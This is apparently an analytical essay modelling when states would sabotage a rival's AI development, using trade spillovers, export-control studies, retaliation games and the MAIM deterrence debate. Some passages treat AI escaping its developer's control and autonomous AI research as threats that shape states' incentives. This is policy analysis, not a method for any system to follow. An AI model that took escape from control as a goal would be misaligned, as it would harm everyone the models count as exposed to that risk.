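If the prize B is 40, the spillover t would have to reach 10 to rule out sabotage. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage will therefore not be persuaded by ordinary arguments about trade. For everyone else, a modest spillover can rule out sabotage, especially when one side is far ahead. If B is 4, a state ten times as capable as its rival gains only 0.33 in standing from each unit the rival loses, so a spillover of 0.33 removes its motive.

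These thresholds apply only to small setbacks. Suppose t is 1.2. If the state cuts the rival's capability from 1 to 0.9, it gains about 0.11 in standing and loses 0.12 in spillover, a slight net loss. If it cuts the rival's capability to zero, it gains 2 and loses 1.2. A small act of sabotage can therefore leave the state worse off when a crippling one would leave it better off. Total destruction brings a net gain unless t is 2 or more. These figures leave out the cost of the attack and the retaliation it would provoke.

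### What to count in a and what to count in t

A useful test is to imagine that the rival's AI sector disappeared. The term a covers the benefits from the state's own AI that would remain, such as faster drug discovery in its laboratories, and t covers the benefits that would be lost, including profits from selling chips to the rival.

The spillover can also be negative. Fornaro and Wolf (2025), in *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony*, argue that clusters of high-tech firms earn "technological rents" for the countries that host them. Tariffs on high-tech imports can capture some of these rents by shifting innovation from foreign to domestic firms, although other countries lose more than the country imposing the tariffs gains. If a rival's AI companies win rents that the state's companies would otherwise earn, the rival's progress costs the state money.

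The analyst must count those lost rents only once. Suppose each unit of the rival's capability brings the state 0.4 in cheaper products and published research, brings 0.2 in chip sales, and costs 0.3 in business lost to the rival's companies. Then t is 0.3 and the threshold is about 2.9. If B already includes the business that goes to whoever is ahead, the analyst should leave out the 0.3, which makes t 0.6 and raises the threshold to 5.

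Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, show that a country would lower its tax on exports to another country if it benefits from that country's higher productivity and the exports help that country learn. By the same logic, a state with a positive t could have an economic reason to help its rival improve its AI.

### Why a leader may refuse to share technology

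A rival can spend the proceeds of better technology on weapons. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "guns-versus-butter" model, in which a technology leader and a laggard each divide their resources between arms and consumer goods. The technology is dual-use, so it makes a country better at producing both.

In the first stage of the game, the leader shares its technology with the laggard only if both agree. In the second, each country divides its resources between guns and butter. If peace holds, each consumes its own butter and the guns are worthless. If conflict breaks out, the two use their guns to compete for a share of all the butter. Camacho and colleagues call the probability of peace "output security".

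A transfer lets the laggard produce more butter, which enlarges the total the two countries might fight over. But it also makes the laggard better at making guns, and both countries end up arming more. The benefit always outweighs the extra cost of arming for the laggard, but it may not for the leader.

The table shows an example in which the leader has effective resources of 100 and, in a conflict, each country's share of the butter equals its share of the guns. The laggard has the quantity of guns it chooses when the chance of conflict is 80%.

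| Laggard's resources | Its guns | Leader's payoff, 80% chance of conflict | Leader's payoff, 20% chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70.7 | 86.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 52.7 | 85.8 |
| 30 | 26 | 46 | 86.5 |
| 60 | 32 | 52 | 88 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 |

When conflict is likely, a very weak laggard puts all its resources into guns, because it has little butter of its own to lose and could win a lot from the leader. At this stage, better technology only lets it make more guns. Once its resources pass about 25, the laggard also makes butter, and its further progress raises the leader's payoff.

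A leader facing a laggard with 4 will therefore refuse to share, even if the laggard would catch up completely, because the leader's payoff would fall from 70.7 to 60. If the laggard starts at 15, the leader will agree to a transfer that brings it to 100. But if the laggard can absorb only enough technology to reach 30, the leader will refuse, because its payoff would fall from 52.7 to 46. A laggard that is slow to absorb new methods therefore remains at the stage where it spends most of its resources on arms.

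When conflict is unlikely, neither country arms much, so the leader has little to fear from sharing and accepts a full transfer from any starting point in the table. The leader therefore refuses when the technology gap is large, output security is low and the ability to absorb the technology is limited. Together these conditions can produce what Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap", in which a country stays backward because a potential enemy will not let it catch up.

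The laggard with 4 is a poor match for AI, because most 2026 estimates put Chinese models only months behind American ones. Near parity, the leader in the example gains 0.2 for each unit the laggard gains, even with an 80% chance of conflict. This gain is not evidence of a trade spillover, because the model leaves out trade. The leader benefits only because there is more butter to seize if the two fight. Harm from the rival's guns belongs in B, so an analyst who has counted it there should not also subtract it from t.

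Camacho and colleagues tested the theory on patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018, using the patents as a proxy for technology transfers and sanctions as a proxy for conflict. They compared transfers from leaders to laggards with all others, such as those between two leaders. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent on average when there was conflict, when the technological gap was larger and when the laggard was less able to absorb technology. The pattern held when they measured conflict differently or changed how they sorted countries into leaders and laggards.

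This fits the theory, but so do other explanations. Sanctions can interrupt business directly, whatever the motive behind them. A company may also not bother to patent an invention in a country where nobody can copy it, which would produce the same link with absorptive capacity even if no government blocked anything. Patents also cover only published inventions, and much of the knowledge that AI laboratories guard is unpublished.

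### What restrictions do to both economies

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) points out that standard trade models usually hold each country's technology fixed, so they miss the know-how that spreads through trade. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) includes this spread in a model of 17 major economies and the rest of the world. In the model, producers learn from the countries and industries whose goods they buy. Companies with more customers also earn more from a new invention, so they invest more in research and development (R&D).

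They measured this learning with patent citations, a proxy for knowledge flows. Because knowledge flows can also increase trade, they looked at changes in trade that had other causes, such as improvements in aircraft that made some routes cheaper. In their main estimate, 10% more trade leads to about 3% more citations.

Ma and colleagues represented American export controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in industries with military as well as civilian uses. Chinese technology in computers and electronics then falls by 2.2%, because the industry learns less from American goods. American R&D in the same industry falls by 1.1%, because its companies lose Chinese customers. Denial can therefore reduce a state's own capability. Suppose a control lowers the rival's capability by 0.3 units and the state's own by 0.05. With a = 1, B = 4 and no spillover (t = 0), the control is worth 0.3 − 0.1 =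 0.2. It is worth 0.05 when t is 0.5, and it is a net loss when t is above about 0.67.

The model also gives the effects of several policies on national income.

| American policy in the November 2025 version | US real income | China's real income |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as a 30% export tax | −0.06% | −0.39% |
| Export controls, as a 100% export tax | −0.05% | −0.82% |
| Tariffs on China that are best for US income | +3.95% | +6.49% |
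| Tariffs that also aim to lower China's income | +1.43% | −1.05% |
| Tariffs and domestic subsidies that are best for US income | +11.58% | +6.97% |

The trade policy that is best for American income includes a 65.4% subsidy on exports of computers and electronics to China. Having more Chinese customers gives American companies a reason to invent, and their inventions help other American industries. China also benefits, because it learns from the goods it buys. If the American government also wanted China to be poorer, its best policy would be to tax many of these exports so heavily that trade in them nearly stopped.

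The size of these gains is open to some doubt. American R&D in computers and electronics rises by 375% under the export subsidy, which would require far more researchers. When Ma and colleagues hold R&D fixed, the best tariffs raise American income by just 0.35% and lower China's by 0.12%. So whether both countries gain depends on how much companies raise R&D in response to a bigger market. The tariff calculations also assume that China does not retaliate.

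The three economists released a new version in June 2026. The abstract of Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) still says that American export controls slow technological progress in both countries, by sharply reducing the flow of knowledge into China and lowering American R&D. It also still describes a trade-off between limiting what China learns and sustaining American innovation, but gives no income figures. The direction of the effects is therefore better supported than the exact percentages from November.

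Chinese companies may also respond more strongly than the November model implies. In that model, Chinese R&D rises in most of the controlled industries but falls by 1.2% in computers and electronics. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that suppliers of controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products. More patents need not mean better products, but denial may not slow a rival for long.

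### The k implied by choosing a poorer rival

The income figures can show how much a government would have to care about relative gains to choose one policy over another. Compared with the tariffs that are best for American income, tariffs that also aim to make China poorer lower American income by 3.95 − 1.43 = 2.52 points and China's by 6.49 + 1.05 = 7.54 points. Choosing them makes sense only if taking a point off China's income is worth more to the American government than 2.52/7.54, or about a third, of a point of American income.

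In Grieco's formula, reducing the rival's gains by one unit is worth as much to the state as gaining k/(1 + k) of a unit itself, so a weight of a third implies that k is about 0.5. That value is not extreme, but it is higher than the roughly 0.3 at which someone would choose slow growth for both countries in Reich's experiment.

Ma and colleagues used a weight of only 0.1 on China's losses, but their November figures are inconsistent. At that weight, the tariffs best for American income score 3.95 − 0.65 = 3.3, and the hostile ones score 1.43 + 0.11, or about 1.5. The first set should therefore be optimal, yet the paper reports the second. The weight or one of the results may be wrong, or the numerical search may have missed a better solution. Until the inconsistency is explained, the figures cannot show that a weight of 0.1 is enough to justify a hostile policy.

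The answer also depends on what the government would do otherwise. Compared with doing nothing, the milder export controls are worthwhile once k passes 0.18, and the stricter ones once it passes about 0.07, so an official who compares controls only with the status quo could support them with very little concern for relative gains. Compared with the best tariffs, the same controls are worthwhile only at a much higher k.

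No value of k makes the hostile tariffs better than the combination of tariffs and domestic subsidies. The combination gives the United States more income and a larger relative gain over China, 4.61 points compared with 2.48. If these numbers are right, even a government that cares mostly about the gap should prefer to invest at home. It might do better by combining the subsidies with hostile tariffs, a policy the paper does not report. These comparisons treat 1% of each country's income as equally important, although the two economies differ in size.

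None of these results is a direct estimate of t. American and Chinese incomes may rise together because both respond to American inventions, so the shared rise doesn't show that China's progress made Americans richer. To show that, an analyst needs a case in which something raises Chinese capability while American policy stays the same. Ju, Ma and colleagues come closer in *Trade wars and industrial policy competitions*, which models the subsidies in "Made in China 2025", China's plan for its advanced industries. Under their main assumptions, the subsidies tend to raise welfare in both countries. That suggests a positive t for manufacturing, though the result depends heavily on assumptions about how much cheaper production becomes at scale.

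### Influence over third countries

A dominant power can also profit from other countries' dependence on its technology. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two such powers that sell inputs to each other and finished products to the rest of the world. The United States, for example, might sell chips to Chinese companies that use them to build AI services, which then compete with American services abroad. Each power first decides how much to tax or subsidise its exports to the other. It then threatens to cut third countries off from its products unless they make payments, offer political concessions or change which power they buy from.

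How much a power can demand from a third country depends on how well that country would do without it. Suppose a country earns 10 with access to both American and Chinese AI and 8 with Chinese AI alone. The United States can demand at most 2. If restricting chip sales makes Chinese AI worse, the country might earn 9.5 with both and only 5 with Chinese AI alone, so the United States could demand up to 4.5. The restriction raises the most it can demand by 2.5. If the lost chip sales would have brought a profit of 1, the United States still has a net gain of 1.5.

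Now suppose the country uses American and Chinese AI for unrelated purposes and would lose 5 without the American systems, however good the Chinese ones were. Restricting chips would then cost 1 in profit without increasing Washington's influence. Clayton and colleagues therefore expect containment when the two powers' products are close substitutes, and accommodation when they serve different needs. Containment is also more likely if third countries find a power's own products especially valuable. A power that accommodates its rival may even encourage other countries to buy from the rival, which will then need more of the power's inputs.

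In the payoff formula, the influence belongs in B and the chip profits in t. Which is larger may depend on the AI product. Two general-purpose chatbots are close substitutes for many users, while a Chinese system for running Chinese-made factory equipment may have no American equivalent.

Influence also doesn't rise evenly with market share. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that controlling 95% of an input gives disproportionately more influence than controlling 85%, because a customer with a small but usable alternative can resist most demands. This weakens the case for modestly setting back China's AI. If third countries can already download a good Chinese model, they still have an alternative when its successor is somewhat worse. The case for acting before a usable alternative exists is stronger, but for much of today's AI,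 one already does.

The same article gives a reason for restraint. Countries that expect a dominant power to exploit their dependence start building alternatives, which shrinks the network that gave the power its influence, so the dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its own use of pressure. An American attempt to cripple Chinese AI might worry customers elsewhere who depend on American systems and push them toward alternatives. Neither t nor s would include the resulting loss, so the analyst would have to count it separately against the operation.

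### From income figures to values for AI

None of these models represents frontier AI. Ma and colleagues start from the world economy of 2015–2019 and combine all services into one industry, so AI software is grouped with banking and haircuts. They also compare long-run income levels, which are of little use for judging a race in which a lead of a few months might matter. Camacho and colleagues, and Clayton and colleagues in their model of two powers, derive results from general assumptions about technology and do not measure the value of an AI system.

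National income is also a poor measure of power. A country whose economy is 1% smaller can still afford a few very large data centres, and losing access to the best chips could delay a military system by a year while barely changing national income. The size of a policy's effect on a rival's income therefore can't establish by itself whether the policy weakened the rival.

An income estimate misses trade's effect on disputes between countries. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) combine a trade model with a model of negotiations over disputes that could lead to war. The concessions that countries make and the risk of escalation both depend on how much they would lose in a war, including trade. They find that America's growing dependence on Chinese products and markets made disputes more costly for it, so trading less with China could bring geopolitical benefits. But a country with less trade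 to lose also has less reason to avoid a war. An analyst who judges that the rival's AI industry ties the two economies together should allow for these effects when estimating the risk of conflict, instead of adding an arbitrary amount to t.

The value of t probably differs more between kinds of AI than between experts' estimates for any one kind, so it helps to divide what an operation would damage by kind. Suppose four-fifths of the capability lost would be commercial, with a t of 0.6, and the rest military, with a t of zero. The average t is then 0.48, and with a = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is about 3.8. It would be 2 for an operation that did the same harm to the rival's standing but damaged only military systems. A large data centre may serve hospitals, exporters and intelligence agencies, so a government that targets the intelligence agencies could easily lose the benefits it gets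 from the hospitals and exporters.

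## Add detection, retaliation and agreed restraint

The thresholds so far don't account for the possibility that a rival may find out who sabotaged its AI and respond. The analyst therefore has to subtract an expected penalty from the value of sabotage. The penalty is the chance that the rival identifies the saboteur, multiplied by the harm its response would do.

Suppose two equal states have a = 1, B = 4 and no spillover. One more unit of capability is worth 2 to a state, and one less unit for its rival is worth 1. With a small budget, the state could add 0.02 units to its own capability, worth 0.04, or remove 0.06 units from its rival's, worth 0.06. Without retaliation, sabotage is the better choice. But if the rival has a 10% chance of identifying the saboteur, and its response would reduce the saboteur's payoff by 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.03. Sabotage is then worth only 0.03, less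 than the 0.04 the state would gain by spending the budget on its own AI.

An unlikely response can account for most of the expected penalty. Suppose the rival traces half of all such operations and goes to war over one in fifty of those it traces. If the saboteur would lose 50 in a war, this adds 0.5 to its expected penalty, far more than it could gain from the operation. An analyst who considers only the most likely response, such as sanctions, would leave out this part of the penalty.

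A rival may also blame a state that did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI system are hard to predict even when the software has no faults, so an ordinary failure can look like sabotage. Suppose the rival would blame the state 40% of the time after an attack and 10% of the time without one. The estimate should then use the 30 percentage points that attacking adds to the risk of a response. The threat of a response does little to deter a government that expects to be blamed anyway.

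### A sabotage game for two states

In a simple game where both states can sabotage each other, each decides whether to halve the other's capability, at a loss of 0.3 to itself, without knowing the other's choice. As before, a = 1, B = 4 and both capabilities start at 1.

If both hold back, each gets 1 from using its own AI and 2 from half of the prize, or 3 in total. If only one attacks, it ends up with two-thirds of the combined capability, so it gets 1 + 2.67 − 0.3 = 3.37, and its victim gets 0.5 + 1.33 = 1.83. If both attack, they are equal again but with half the capability, and each gets 0.5 + 2 − 0.3 = 2.2.

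| The state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1.83 |
| State attacks | 3.37 | 2.2 |

Attacking adds 0.37 to the state's payoff whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 2.2, when each would have got 3 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an expected penalty of more than 0.37 for attacking would end it by making restraint the better choice for each state.

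Retaliation in kind could supply that penalty. A victim that responds by halving the attacker's capability raises its own payoff from 1.83 to 2.2, so its threat to retaliate is believable. The attacker's payoff falls from 3.37 to 2.2, a loss of 1.17, which is enough to deter the attack if the chance of identifying the attacker is above about 31%.

The result changes if AI is useful only for winning the prize (a = 0). Each state then gets 2 if both hold back and 1.7 if both attack. The difference is only the 0.3 each spends on attacking, because each still gets half of the prize. Retaliation also hurts less, reducing the attacker's payoff by 0.67, so the chance of identifying the attacker has to be above 55% to deter an attack.

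A contest for a purely positional prize, one whose value lies only in being ahead of a rival, is zero-sum. One side's loss is the other's gain, so both can end up worse off only through the resources they use to attack each other. The more positional a technology is, the smaller the shared interest in restraint. Even if governments greatly fear a technology, they have little to gain from agreeing to restrain it if all they fear is coming second.

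### When the game repeats

Two states that expect to meet again have another reason to hold back. Suppose they play the game every year, rebuild to a capability of 1 between rounds, and hold back until one of them attacks. After that, both attack every year. The state that attacks first gains 0.37 that year and loses 0.8 in every later year.

Whether that deters the state depends on its discount factor, which is the value it puts on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. With a = 1 and B = 4, restraint lasts if the discount factor is at least 0.31. The table gives the minimum for other values.

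| Own-use value (a) | Positional prize (B) | Both hold back | Lone saboteur | Both attack | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.37 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.37 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 40 | 21 | 27.37 | 20.2 | 0.89 |

The second row requires more patience because mutual attack is less painful, and the third because a lone saboteur gains so much. A spillover reduces the patience required. With a = 1 and B = 4, the minimum falls to 0.1 when t is 0.5, and the temptation to sabotage disappears when t is above about 0.73.

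These figures assume that the victim always identifies the attacker. If it does so only one time in four, and otherwise treats the damage as an accident, the minimum rises from 0.31 to 0.65 when a = 1 and from 0.55 to 0.83 when a = 0. The assumption that both states rebuild within a year is also optimistic. If the victim took five years to recover, the saboteur would keep its advantage longer and have more reason to attack.

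A decisive win would end the repeated game, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. The discount factor therefore has to include the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's but believes there is a 70% chance that someone will have won by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is below the 0.31 threshold, so it attacks. It would attack even if its 70% estimate were wrong.

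A known end date is just as damaging. Nothing deters an attack in the last round, so neither side expects restraint then. Each side then has nothing to lose by attacking in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Confident public forecasts of the year one side will win the AI race could therefore do harm if governments believed them.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

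MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to deter any state from bidding for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a bid would threaten every other state's survival, whether the bidder kept control of its system or lost it. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that foresaw this would not start. In their view, this is already the default situation between AI superpowers and needs no treaty.

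The argument relies on sabotage being fairly easy. The largest AI projects need huge data centres, which their owners can't currently defend against the fastest missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

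The threat works only if it gives the bid a negative expected value. Suppose sole control is worth 10 to the bidder and the project costs 2. Rivals then need more than an 80% chance of disabling the project. They must also prefer attacking to waiting. If a successful bid would leave a rival 10 worse off and the rival's attack has a 90% chance of working, the attack prevents an expected loss of 9. A rival that expects to lose more than 9 from retaliation will not attack, so the bidder can ignore its threats.

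Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this arrangement needs maintenance. They want each side to know in advance how the other would escalate, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from groups that these threats might not deter, and allowing inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an everyday AI service. In their view, the two sides should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

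The same paper recommends that developers guard their models much better against theft by terrorists, but better security would also make it harder for a rival's spies to check that no bid was under way.

### What each side can see

A state can't deter a project that it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection most fully in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can make up for a lack of either. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and it may be spread over a dozen or more laboratories. Spying is also dangerous,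 because a spy sent to monitor a project can steal from it too.

A state may end up dominated if it misses a rival's real bid, or start a needless conflict if it mistakes a national cloud-computing project for one. An example with invented figures shows how common the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is making a bid, and the state's spies would raise the alarm for 80% of real bids and 20% of harmless projects. When they raise the alarm, there is only a 31% chance that the rival is making a bid. If inspections cut false alarms to 5% of harmless projects, that chance rises to 64%.

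*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blames the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. It argues that frightened states would act on bad intelligence under any arrangement, and that MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But until inspections exist, a widely accepted right to sabotage could make a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

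Arnold also worries that each side might strike first because it expects the other to. In the game, a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does gains no safety by holding back.

### Where to draw the line

In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an obvious trigger for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no comparable trigger. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

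Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, their term for AI systems carrying out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. They reply that by most projections it would take months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines if a recursion proved too late.

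Their line is clearer than "superintelligence", but a country could still approach it gradually. The human share of AI research could shrink from a half to a tenth to almost nothing without any single event that a rival could point to. Outsiders would also have trouble measuring that share.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but the American power grid has never been taken down by one. This is weak evidence that the warning worked, since few governments would have had much to gain from such an attack.

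### Whether the threat is believable

The same American warnings are also a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American review of nuclear policy that left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war, and an American government that expected this would continue its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that vague nuclear threats protect the power grid. If so, they may also protect data centres.

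Wildeford and Delaney also share Rendall and colleagues' concern that training an AI system looks harmless, which makes a strike on a data centre hard to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an analysis by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the think tank RAND, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Their argument may persuade the saboteur's own public, but the expected penalty depends on whether it persuades the country under attack.

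Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could tell who had attacked whom. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not require attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never identify the saboteur. They are right about the developer, and secrecy makes the threat more believable because the saboteur can expect less punishment. However, they also want states to begin with limited attacks that communicate growing alarm. An attack that looks like an accident would not convey alarm, so the saboteur would have to give up some of its secrecy.

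Secrecy also lowers the expected penalty for every kind of sabotage, including an attack on a harmless commercial project. Better ways of identifying attackers would discourage such attacks but make it riskier to stop a real bid for dominance.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government can rebuild a data centre or move its work to another one, and that new methods may let developers spread a project over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects depend on large facilities and fragile supply chains, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. Both sides could be right about different years, so an s estimated from today's concentrated projects may not apply to a project that would start in five years.

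Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a different problem. A state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed. For example, if giving up and being sabotaged would both leave the state with nothing, even a 20% chance of a prize worth 10 is a reason to continue.

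Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying the threat to the riskiest kinds of development, such as a recursion, so that the state can pursue safer ones. This helps deter the state if it would lose something it values by going ahead. Suppose it can keep ordinary AI worth 3 by holding back, and sabotage would destroy that along with the risky project. Gambling on the project is worth only 2, so the state holds back. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want saboteurs to spare everyday AI services. A narrowly aimed attack is less likely to start a war, but it leaves a determined state with less to lose by gambling.

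They add that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop such a state, because the bidder would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Both effects are plausible, but they support a weaker claim than deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress, which would defeat much of the scheme. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

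### When uncontrolled AI threatens both sides

The sabotage game leaves out the possibility that an AI system could escape its developer's control and harm everyone. To include it, let h be the expected harm to each state from a unit of either side's capability. The illustrative formula becomes

U = a·x + B·x/(x + y) − h(x + y)

The shared danger makes sabotage more attractive, because weakening the rival now also makes the state safer, while building its own AI adds to the danger. With a = 1, B = 4 and equal capabilities, the threshold for s/e falls from 2 when h is zero to 0.5 when h is 1. (The danger from the rival's AI works like a negative spillover, so the analyst should not also subtract it from t.)

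It also gives the two states more to agree about. At h = 1, each gets 1 if neither limits its AI and 1.2 if both sabotage each other, so even mutual sabotage is better for both than an unrestricted race. An agreement to halve both capabilities is better still, at 1.5 each, because neither state spends resources on an attack. Such an agreement is better than the race whenever h is above 0.5. But a state that kept its full capability while the other complied would get 2.17. Each state would gain by cheating until h reaches about 2.3, so the agreement needs inspections and some penalty. The threat of sabotage could be that penalty, which is the best argument for MAIM as a support for an agreement.

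Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a moratorium could still be in each state's own interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

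In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. If W and C are both 1, losing control is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

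Racing makes a state more likely to win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when luck plays a small part. The table applies the paper's formulas to equal states, with luck (σ) set at 0.1 (low) and 0.2 (higher).

| Winner's advantage (W) | Role of luck (σ) | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
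|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each pauses if it can trust the other to pause, and races otherwise. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger role.

A large lead changes the result. Suppose the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the laggard races and the frontrunner pauses, the frontrunner still has an 82% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. If both race, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time but loses control in 15% of those cases, which leaves about an 81% chance of a safe win. It therefore pauses even if C is zero. The laggard races unless C is above 3.93, because it would have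 only a 5% chance of winning if it also paused.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ can only measure how much the winner depends on luck. For the same reason, a state that "pauses" in the model is still developing superintelligence, but more slowly and with perfect safety. The results therefore support a slower, more careful race better than they support a ban. The model also leaves out sabotage and assumes a single round.

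Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Polls are weak evidence of what a head of government believes. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Donald Trump said the technology had "some bad elements" but opposed any international regulation that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He seems to see some danger but to care more about staying ahead.

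### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about these dangers. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability.

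Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes an account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The specific military commitment therefore comes from the American account. Bessent also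 said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The incident channel is the part most likely to affect the estimate, because it could reduce false blame. If a Chinese system accidentally caused damage in the United States, Beijing could say so before Washington mistook it for an attack. In the earlier example, if the chance of wrongful blame fell from 10% to 2%, holding back would lower a state's risk by 38 percentage points instead of 30. But a saboteur could use the channel to lie, so its value depends on whether the other side can check the reports. Shared testing methods could make both countries' systems safer, which would lower h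 without requiring either country to slow down.

None of the reported commitments forbids sabotage, limits development or sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Once the channel is working, an analyst could reasonably lower the estimated chance of wrongful blame slightly, but should not change the estimated harm of retaliation.

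## Check the estimate against what governments have done

A government's record can be used to test the earlier steps' estimate of how much it values a rival's loss. A government that has repeatedly given up gains of its own to hold a rival back probably values that loss. If it has instead passed up chances to hold a rival back at little sacrifice, it probably values the loss less than its leaders say in speeches.

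### How a sacrifice reveals a weight

Suppose a government can give up c units of its own gains to make its rival lose d. Under Grieco's formula, this adds kd to the government's payoff and subtracts (1 + k)c, so the sacrifice is worthwhile when

k > c/(d − c)

A government's decisions can narrow the range of its k. If it gives up 1 to make its rival lose 4, its k is at least 1/3. If it then refuses to give up 1 to make the rival lose 3, its k is at most 1/2.

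This is an equivalent k, which may reflect a positional prize, so an analyst who has already estimated B should use it only to check that estimate.

The values of c and d are the ones officials expected when they decided. If they expected a loss of 0.1 from a measure and the loss turned out to be 1, their choice shows only that k was above 0.03, which is almost no information. Ministers may also care less about a company's lost sales than about a budget shortfall, so a loss that is large for the company may seem small to them.

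A government can also hold a rival back for reasons unrelated to the gap. The table lists the main reasons and the kind of conduct that would be evidence against each.

| Other motive | What it would explain | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms want protection | limits on the rival's sales at home | the firms most affected lobby against the measure |
| Fear of dependence | limits on buying from the rival | limits on selling to the rival, which reduce its dependence instead |
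| Fear of a particular military use | limits on buyers with links to the army | limits on every buyer in the country |
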